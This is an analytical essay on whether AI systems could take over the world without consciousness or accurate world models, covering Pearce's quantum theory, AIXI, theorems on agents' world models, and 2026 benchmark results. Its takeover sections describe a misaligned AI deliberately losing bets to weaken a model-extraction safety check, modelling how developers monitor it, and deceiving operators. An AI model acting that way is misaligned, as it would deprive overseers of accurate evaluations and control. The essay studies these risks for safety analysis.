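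Computers can already do some binding in the practical sense. A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small patches and learns how they relate. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that such networks learn to represent whether two patches belong to the same object, without a component designed for this. It does not establish that this improves their performance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the same-object signal weakens as the patches get further apart and separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds.

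Pearce dismisses engineering solutions to the binding problem as workarounds because they don't produce a unified experience, but a workaround may be all a machine needs in order to act. His other evidence is that animals handle unfamiliar surroundings much better than robots do. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) contrasts a clumsy four-legged robot of the time with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed. The comparison shows a limitation of robots in 2012, but we can't tell from it whether the bee's advantage came from conscious experience or simply from better processing.

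### The quantum conjecture

Pearce's own solution to the binding problem relies on superposition. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, which physicists treat as a single state. Pearce suggests that when you see a cat, the neurons that respond to its edges, colour and movement are briefly in one superposition, and that this superposition is your experience of the cat. He also has to assume that experience is the intrinsic nature of the matter that the equations of physics describe.

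The standard objection is that the brain is too warm. Interactions with the surroundings quickly scramble large superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence in the brain would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest-lived superposition would last only a ten-billionth as long as the fastest of those processes. Some defenders of a different quantum theory disputed Tegmark's figures for microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, however, they accepted his result for whole neurons, which are the subject of Pearce's conjecture.

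Pearce does not dispute that the superpositions are this brief. He thinks a mind is an extremely rapid series of them, like the frames of a film, and that signals from the senses select which frames occur. Critics could object that such short-lived states would be random noise. Pearce answers that quantum Darwinism, in which some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings better than others, could favour orderly ones. He admits he has not worked out how this would happen in a brain and calls the whole idea "a hypothesis, no more".

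Pearce has proposed an experiment to test this, described in an essay on the BLTC Research website. Researchers would grow a network of neurons in a dish, train it to recognise various inputs, and note which neurons fire together for each one. They would then use interferometry, which detects the interference patterns that superpositions produce, to look for superpositions lasting less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Pearce predicts that the superpositions would involve exactly the neurons that fire together. If the researchers found no interference, or interference that had nothing to do with the object recognised, he would be wrong. Nobody can yet do this experiment, because neurons have to stay warm to function and current instruments are nowhere near sensitive enough. In the slides for a May 2026 talk, *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, Pearce tells his audience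 to believe what he says about digital computers only if the experiment succeeds.

Success would be astonishing and would suggest that quantum states underlie perception in neurons, but an ordinary computer might still do the same work in another way. Pearce thinks it would be too slow, and compares the task to factoring a 1,500-digit number, but he doesn't prove that seeing a room or predicting a person's behavior is that kind of problem.

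### Knowing what pain is like and predicting what people do

Pearce argues that an AI without experience would not know what experience is like, and that this ignorance would leave it without an ability it needed for a takeover.

The first claim is plausible. Someone blind from birth doesn't know what red looks like, but she can learn that drivers stop at red lights and use this to predict traffic. Pearce gives a similar example. You can reproduce every move of one of Kasparov's chess games from the written record, but you can't learn from it how the pieces felt to the touch. He adds that in life the "textures" of experience are the only reason the game matters. That may be true, but it is a point about value, and an AI could win a game without knowing why it mattered.

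Arvan and Maley, in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, defend something like the first claim without any quantum conjecture. They start from panpsychism, the view that experience or something like it is present in the basic constituents of matter. Brains, they suggest, may form a coherent experience by working directly with physical magnitudes, as a liquid thermometer represents a higher temperature with a taller column. A digital thermometer only changes its digits, say from 72 to 73, and nothing gets bigger. If panpsychism is true, a digital AI might therefore have only scrambled experiences. But this gives us no reason to think the AI would perform badly, since a digital thermometer can be just as accurate as a liquid one.

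Some tasks require conscious experience. Pearce is especially interested in exploring unfamiliar states of consciousness with drugs, and a machine without experience could only collect other people's reports of them. It's hard to see why an AI would need to explore these states to take over the world. Persuading people and predicting what they will do are much more relevant.

People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If you want to know whether a prisoner will talk under torture, it may help to remember being in pain. An AI with no such memories would have to rely on what people have said and done. Pearce accepts that this works to some extent. You can predict that a man will walk to the bus stop again today without understanding his mind, and statistical software can predict stock markets, though not reliably. But he argues that an AI couldn't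 do better by tracking every atom in a person's brain, because the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Con artists predict their victims without such a calculation, and an AI wouldn't need one either. A language model learns from a vast record of people explaining themselves, pleading with one another and changing their minds.

Pearce has two more reasons for doubting that an AI could predict us. Human affairs are chaotic, so small differences can have large effects, and people who hear a prediction about themselves may decide to prove it wrong. Both problems limit conscious forecasters just as much.

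His own theory also makes the second claim harder to defend. He insists that experience affects behaviour, because otherwise it could not cause us to talk about it. But if pain changes what people do, a system without experience can learn from those changes. It would be at a disadvantage mainly where there is little behaviour to learn from, for example in guessing how people would react to a kind of experience that nobody has had before, and a human would have little evidence there too.

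If Pearce is right that digital computers have no minds, then everything AI systems already do, including writing software and holding conversations, can be done without one. The list keeps growing, and researchers can test whether it includes persuasion without first settling what consciousness is. Pearce now expects more from these machines than the phrase "idiots savants" suggests. In his 2026 slides, he refers to "alien intelligences, and soon quasi-superintelligences". Even in 2012 he wrote that his argument "isn't decisive" and that it was safest to be agnostic about whether machines would ever match our ability to read minds. He does firmly rule out "full-spectrum" superintelligence, but he defines that to include mastery of experience, which a takeover might not require.

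### Gizzards, sneezes and robot arms

Yudkowsky and Soares compare experience to the blood in a human arm, which a robot arm doesn't need. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page of their book's online supplement, develops the comparison with examples of what biologists call analogous structures, which do the same job but have different origins. Fireflies make light with a chemical in their own cells, while deep-sea anglerfish carry glowing bacteria. Mammals chew food with teeth, while birds grind it in a gizzard with stones they swallow. Engineers have found other solutions, such as light bulbs and blenders.

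Yudkowsky and Soares also separate an action from the feeling that accompanies it. A sneeze feels a certain way, but the right nerve signals could in principle make a body without a brain go through all the motions of sneezing and feel nothing. They think thoughts are similar. Deep Blue planned its moves without a grandmaster's experience of planning, and the stock market makes good short-term predictions about companies without being aware of anything.

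Pearce agrees that Deep Blue's success is suggestive but won't extrapolate from chess to everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a brain that didn't feel its thoughts might need extra parts to replace whatever the feeling does for us. Perhaps we use that feeling to reflect on our own reasoning. The biological examples give us reason to expect that such parts are possible, but they don't prove it, because while we know exactly what a gizzard has to do, nobody has yet identified exactly what experience does.

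### AIXI, a perfect planner on paper

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

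- Each *q* is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about how the world works. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The agent is now at step *k* and plans ahead to step *m*. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, output everything it has observed so far followed by the possible future it is considering.
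- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so simple hypotheses count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step *m*.
- The other sums add up the possible futures according to their weights. Each "max" assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that later step, and "arg max" picks out the action to take now.

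Suppose AIXI has pulled a lever three times and received a reward each time. One program that fits these observations is "the lever always gives a reward", and another is "the lever gives three rewards and then stops". If the second program is five bits longer, it gets 1/32 of the weight of the first. AIXI will pull the lever again unless another action has a higher expected reward.

No term in the formula refers to experience. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some of the programs would be large enough to amount to whole universes, perhaps with conscious observers inside them. But those observers would not choose AIXI's actions.

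Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, including some that run forever, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. The formula also places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas a real computer is part of that world and can be switched off. AIXI therefore shows that superb prediction and planning with no conscious step involves no contradiction, but not that a machine with limited time and memory could do nearly as well. Any real system needs shortcuts, and the formula doesn't rule out that the only good ones involve conscious experience.

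Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if real-world planning requires consciousness, the reason must be something that AIXI leaves out. Pearce offers such a reason. He grants that a computer with infinite time and memory could simulate the behaviour of anything that can be put into digital form, and denies only that real computers could do the hard parts fast enough. AIXI doesn't answer his objection, because it is defined as having unlimited time and memory.

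### Theories that give consciousness a function

Some scientific theories are more specific about what consciousness does. The best known is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and they compete for a workspace with little room. Information that gets in is broadcast to all the other processes, and being conscious of something consists in this broadcast. If a child steps into the road while you are chatting and driving, for example, the theory holds that the sight of the child reaches the processes behind speech, movement and memory, so you stop talking, brake and remember it afterwards.

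Not all skilled behaviour seems to need this. A woman known as DF, who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, cannot recognise objects by sight but still uses vision to guide her movements. Supporters of the theory would expect the workspace to matter more in unfamiliar situations and in plans with many steps, and a takeover would involve plenty of both. An AI without a workspace might therefore be too limited to succeed.

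But the theory describes the workspace in terms of where information goes, and programmers can write software that moves information in the same way. If the broadcast is all that consciousness requires, an AI with such software would be conscious, and any limit on non-conscious systems would not apply to it. If consciousness also requires something else, such as living cells, the AI would have the function without the experience. Either way, a computer could have the ability. The same reasoning applies to theories that link consciousness to monitoring one's own thoughts. A theory implies a limit on computers only if it implies both that consciousness does something indispensable and that no computer could do the same work in a reasonable time. Pearce's theory meets both conditions, but it rests on a conjecture that nobody has been able to test.

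Integrated information theory also gives reason to doubt that computers could be conscious. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration among a system's physical parts, which current digital hardware almost entirely lacks. Arvan and Maley explain that, under this theory, two systems can give the same output for every input even though only one of them is conscious. A digital machine could therefore be a "zombie", with no consciousness, and still be as capable as its conscious counterpart.

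## How accurate a model of the world does goal pursuit require?

To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions will do, and AI researchers have argued for decades about how accurate those predictions must be. If planning needs only a crude model of the world, an AI could become dangerous while it still misunderstands most of what goes on around it. Otherwise, a poor model could hold back even an AI whose goal was to seize power.

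### Brooks and the case against internal models

Early AI programs relied on descriptions of the world that engineers wrote by hand. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need them. A robot can instead keep sensing its surroundings and reacting to them, because "the world is its own best model". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns away whenever it bumps into something can clean a room without a floor plan.

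Other researchers thought that flexible planning requires an internal model. Someone packing for a week in the mountains, for example, has to predict weather they can't yet observe. But accurate models of real-world systems are hard to learn, and errors in a model lead to worse plans. A system that learned directly which action to take in each situation might avoid this problem, and engineers have built such "model-free" systems that handle a wide range of tasks.

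Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, from video generators to the rules a system uses to pick its actions. An explicit world model is a component that predicts what will happen next. A navigation app, for example, uses its map to predict how long each route will take. An implicit world model is information about the world present only in the system's choices. A taxi driver may be unable to draw a map of the city, but you could learn which streets are slow at five o'clock by watching where she turns. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out that Brooks's argument leaves room for implicit models.

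### The theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have at least an implicit model of the world.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with some probability. For instance, if the agent is at a stiff door and pushes it, the door might open with probability 0.3. The theorem is about how accurately the agent's behaviour reflects such a probability, *P*. It assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in, that it has at least two actions to choose from, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions.

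A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

The theorem allows the agent to fall short of the best possible agent by up to a set proportion, its failure rate δ. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem as stated assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

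An observer can then work out an estimate of *P*, written *P̂*, from the agent's choices alone, and the error is never larger than this:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable (a smaller δ) or can handle longer goals (a larger *n*). The proof doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent, or on whether it is conscious.

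### Reading predictions from choices

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets, for example to learn what its behaviour implies about the stiff door. The agent first presses a red or a blue button, then pushes the door on 25 separate occasions. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, and a competent agent will usually choose the one that is more likely to succeed.

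The observer repeats the offer with different values of *k*. The agent presses blue when *k* is 0, because "more than 0" is almost certain to succeed, and red when *k* is 25, because "at most 25" can't fail. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most 6 openings is 34% and the chance of at most 7 is 51%, so a perfect agent switches from blue to red when *k* reaches 7. The observer then divides 7 by 25 to get an estimate of 0.28, close to the true value of 0.3.

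A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent may choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. At *k* = 7 the chances are 51% and 49%, so it may press either button. At *k* = 8 they are 68% and 32%, so it has to press red. It therefore switches at 7 or 8, and the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32.

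The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let *N* be the number of pushes and *k\** the value at which the agent switches. The agent chose "more than *k\** − 1" just before it switched, so the chance of at least *k\** openings can't be much below one half. More exactly, it is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 47% when δ is 0.1. The same is true of the chance of at most *k\** openings. So *k\** can't be far from the average number of openings, which is *NP*. A standard result in probability, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, turns this into a limit:

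$$|k^*-NP|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

Dividing by *N* gives the error in the estimate. Each push involves two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. The button adds one more, so *N* pushes give a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. Substituting this gives the bound in the theorem.

### How large the error can be

The table shows the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1.

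| Depth of goals (*n*) | Tries (*N*) | Largest error if *P* = 0.5 | Largest error if *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.061 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

Competence at short goals does little to guarantee an accurate world model. An agent that can handle seven sub-goals might still act as if a 50% chance were 20% or 80%. If it can handle 501, the probability implied by its choices must be within about three percentage points of the true one. The maximum error shrinks with the square root of the number of sub-goals, so halving it takes about four times as many. The actual error may be much smaller, as in the door example.

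Even an unreliable agent needs an accurate world model to pursue long goals. Suppose its failure rate is 0.9, meaning that it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it meets this standard for all goals up to depth 501, its model's estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1.

The last column of the table shows that a capable agent can still have a poor model of rare events. At a depth of 51, the possible error for an event with a 1% chance is 0.021, about twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is, and still meet the standard. To bring the possible error down to half the probability, the agent would have to handle goals with 881 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may have no need to learn about rare events. Some of these could matter a great deal in a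 takeover attempt, such as an engineer happening to read a particular log file.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on a computer. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked well on average. The agents planned with explicit models built from their exploration. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

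### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is useless when *n* is 1, and Richens and colleagues proved a companion theorem to find out why. It covers "myopic" agents, which must achieve every goal immediately after their first action. The choices of even a perfect myopic agent place no limit on the transition probabilities.

A myopic agent needs to know only which action is best. Suppose pushing and pulling are equally likely to open a door. An agent that wants the door open at the next moment can push, and no other agent will do better. It would make the same choice whether the door opened 1% or 99% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. Brooks was therefore right about some agents, since one that only reacts to the present moment can perform optimally without a world model.

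In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, a result known as the good regulator theorem. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem's "model" can be a rule that assigns the same action to every state. A heater that is always on would count as a model in this sense, although it contains no prediction about the room's temperature.

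### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent's world model is harder to infer from its choices if the agent randomises. An agent that tossed a coin over every bet would always have at least half the best agent's chance of success, but nothing could be inferred from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and gets a looser bound on the error. With 25 tries, a failure rate of 0.1 and an outcome that has an even chance, the error can be as large as 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

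Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The original bets count every order in which the door could open, say, 7 times out of 25. His bets offer a choice between just two sequences, such as the door opening twice in a row or staying shut six times in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, these have probabilities of 9% and about 12%. With seven failures in a row instead of six, the second probability falls to about 8% and a perfect agent changes its choice, which again reveals roughly what *P* is.

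His result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, as if it lived in complete darkness. The goals have no time limit, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually find the door and push it. It can do as well as any other agent if it presses the right button at the start, and that choice depends only on *P*. It may even achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred to what the agent observes, an agent in the dark could be perfect and know nothing about its surroundings. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

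*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids some of this oddity by using bets about what the agent will observe. Nayebi proves that an agent that does well on average must usually bet correctly when one outcome is clearly more likely. The result also covers agents like those in the experiment, which did well overall but failed completely at a few goals. A single bet shows only whether the agent treats an outcome as more likely than not, but a series of bets at different odds reveals the probability.

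Nayebi also derives a requirement for memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but a guard has just left one and is about to enter the other. An agent that can't remember which corridor it is in will bet the same way in both and be wrong in one of them. But the requirement applies only to differences that the bets test. If no goal depends on where the guard is, the agent doesn't need to keep track of him.

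### Knowing only the parts that matter

The theorem covers agents that are good at a wide range of goals, and no realistic agent is good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is less than perfect and reacts only to its current state, no upper limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every length. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible one to manage a certain step has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of achieving a goal that requires that step 500 times.

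Lu and colleagues therefore test whether an agent bets well on a single transition. They show that if it does, its implied estimate of that transition's probability must be accurate, even if its other estimates are wrong. They tried the test in a simulated maze with 625 states, on an agent that had learned from limited random exploration. When they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, it reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

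A long plan may depend on only a few such bottlenecks. Someone buying a train ticket online has to get through the login page and the payment form, but can be badly mistaken about the rest of the website. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. It proves that these agents must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to what the user wants. In its tests with tabletop robots, partial models led to higher rewards than full ones.

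An agent with a single goal needs even less. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much you learn about an environment from the best policy for one goal, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. They assume that you start with no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Each possible policy is then equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best gives you information equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions.

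In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, a specialist's policy can be written in about 46 bits, or roughly six typed characters. A full description of the same environment would contain 1,900 independent probabilities. A perfect specialist's policy can therefore reveal very little about the environment, because it shows which action is best in each state but not what the other actions would have led to.

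### What follows for takeover

The theorem supports part of the objection that AI systems understand the world too poorly to take it over. A takeover would probably require making long plans and revising them when people respond. An AI that could reliably carry out long plans for many different goals would have to behave as if it had an accurate model of the world. An AI whose behaviour shows that it badly misjudges ordinary events doesn't have that general ability. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of a world that is complex, open-ended and often unpredictable.

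A good model isn't enough to achieve a goal either. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what each move will do to the board, but will still lose to a strong player.

Richens and colleagues do not discuss takeover, which differs from the goals in their theorem in two ways that weaken the objection. First, it is one goal in one setting, so an AI might succeed with a poor model of most of the world if it had a good model of the few things its plan depended on, such as how its developers monitor it. Second, the AI wouldn't have to be reliable, since one that would succeed once in twenty attempts would still be very dangerous. However, taking control of the world would involve dealing with many people and institutions, so it's plausible that the plan would require broad competence, though this doesn't follow from the theorem.

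The agents in the theorem also pursue whatever goal an observer gives them. As a safety measure, Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. But a misaligned AI might deliberately lose some of the bets. Its measured failure rate would then rise, and the guarantee would weaken or disappear even though the AI's own predictions were as good as before.

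Another mismatch is that the probabilities in the theorem never change, whereas people learn from experience. An AI that deceives its operators once will find them harder to deceive the next time. We could treat the operators' memories as part of the state of the environment, but then the environment could never return to its state before the first deception.

This conflicts with the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, which the proof needs because the agent has to keep coming back to the same door. Nayebi also makes this assumption, to rule out environments with permanently isolated regions, which he contrasts with realistic control problems. A takeover would lead into such a region, since by definition people could not take back control. A failed attempt might be equally final for the AI if its developers shut it down and deleted it.

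An AI can't have 25 tries at an event that can happen only once, so the theorem sets no minimum for how accurately the AI must predict it. An AI could be excellent at everything it can practise and still misjudge the decisive step. It might attempt a takeover that was bound to fail, or hold back from one that would have succeeded. Its judgement would depend on how well it could extrapolate from similar but reversible situations, which researchers would have to find out by testing what trained models have learned.

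## Are the world models of AI systems too limited for a takeover?

Researchers can test how well an AI system understands some part of the world by giving it a problem unlike those it trained on. Some systems predict familiar events almost perfectly but fail as soon as the question changes. During 2026, however, the best models learned to work out the rules of games they had never seen. Some critics think such progress has a limit, because no machine could ever model a society well enough to rule it.

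### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also explains tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether an AI that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law by itself.

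They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues then gave the network some further training on a new task, which was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law for this force is

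$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have learned the new task easily, but its answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for the formula that best fitted those answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the data were good enough.

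They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always suggested legal moves. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were often the same as on the real one. It had tracked just enough of the board to do the task it was trained for.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the orbit network's failure and first found a problem with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and inside the network a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Because gravity depends on distance, the network couldn't calculate it without representing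 distances accurately.

Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They solved this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. But it still learned Kepler's ellipses, and it learned Newton's force only when they limited its input to the last two positions.

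The reason is easiest to see for a planet with no force acting on it. The planet would cover the same distance in the same direction in every interval, so two positions would be enough to predict the third. Gravity bends the path by a small amount:

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Here *r* is the planet's position at successive moments, Δ*t* is the time between them and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that is given only two positions has the first two terms and must compute the third, which requires the force. A network that is given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues could read the force almost exactly from the internal activity of the two-position network, and less exactly from that of the hundred-position network. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly from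 the hundred-position network, and less exactly from the other.

The hundred-position network also made better predictions, because one slightly wrong position hardly affects a curve fitted to a hundred. So training a network for accuracy alone may lead it away from the underlying law. This makes little difference until conditions change. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but a network that continues ellipses would predict that the planet would keep orbiting.

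An AI attempting a takeover would have learned from data about how people behave in a world where no AI has seriously tried to seize power. If its model of people only continued the patterns in that data, its predictions might fail when the attempt made people behave differently.

We can't tell from the orbit experiments whether AI agents have this weakness. The networks were small and were trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times, and the model can write a program that applies it. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the forces at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have replaced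 all three.

The remedy Liu and colleagues found has limits too. They knew which law they wanted the network to learn, but nobody has an equation for politics that could guide a similar choice. They also showed only that the force could be read from the network's activity, which doesn't guarantee that the network could use it in a new task.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A takeover plan would probably have many steps, so an AI would need to be reliable as well as knowledgeable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the steamless coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

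Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that at least one leading model got wrong. They kept those that at least three out of four people could solve and added three variants of each, which gave them 136 groups of four questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

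If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. When planning, an agent can often catch an occasional slip by redoing the work, but this won't help if it makes the same mistake every time.

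Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. The models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to fix this. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. This resembles the orbit network's tendency to continue a familiar curve.

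The selection of exam questions favored people over the models. Kelly and colleagues chose questions because models had failed them, and dropped questions that too many people had failed. Even on the remaining questions, people were right only 91% of the time on a single try, and nobody asked them to be right 16 times in a row. Armies and companies function despite such errors because their members check one another's work. AI agents can also check their work, for instance by running code, but the exam allowed no tools.

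Visual mistakes would seriously handicap an AI that had to steer robots through a cluttered building, but they would matter less to one that worked mainly in text and code. They are also becoming less common. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, fell 16.6 points short of perfect consistency on the exam, compared with 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

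*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests more directly whether an AI can build a model of something new. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each control does, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning. Human testers could solve all of the games.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people had written by hand for it, but that software didn't help on an unfamiliar game, where the model scored 0%.

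OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 that spring (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Results*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By November GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 was scoring 79%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

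The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had already described the effect of such settings on an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Some of the model's apparent inability to understand the games was therefore due to poor memory. A low score on a test like this may reflect the software around a model more than the model itself, so it is a weak reason to think AI systems are too limited for a takeover.

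GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels in the adapted setup. It kept notes on each game's rules and the positions of objects in a compact algebraic shorthand it had made up. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote different programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. It then wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

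Systems that almost anyone could run are not far behind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on an openly available model that runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56 on the test's public leaderboard.

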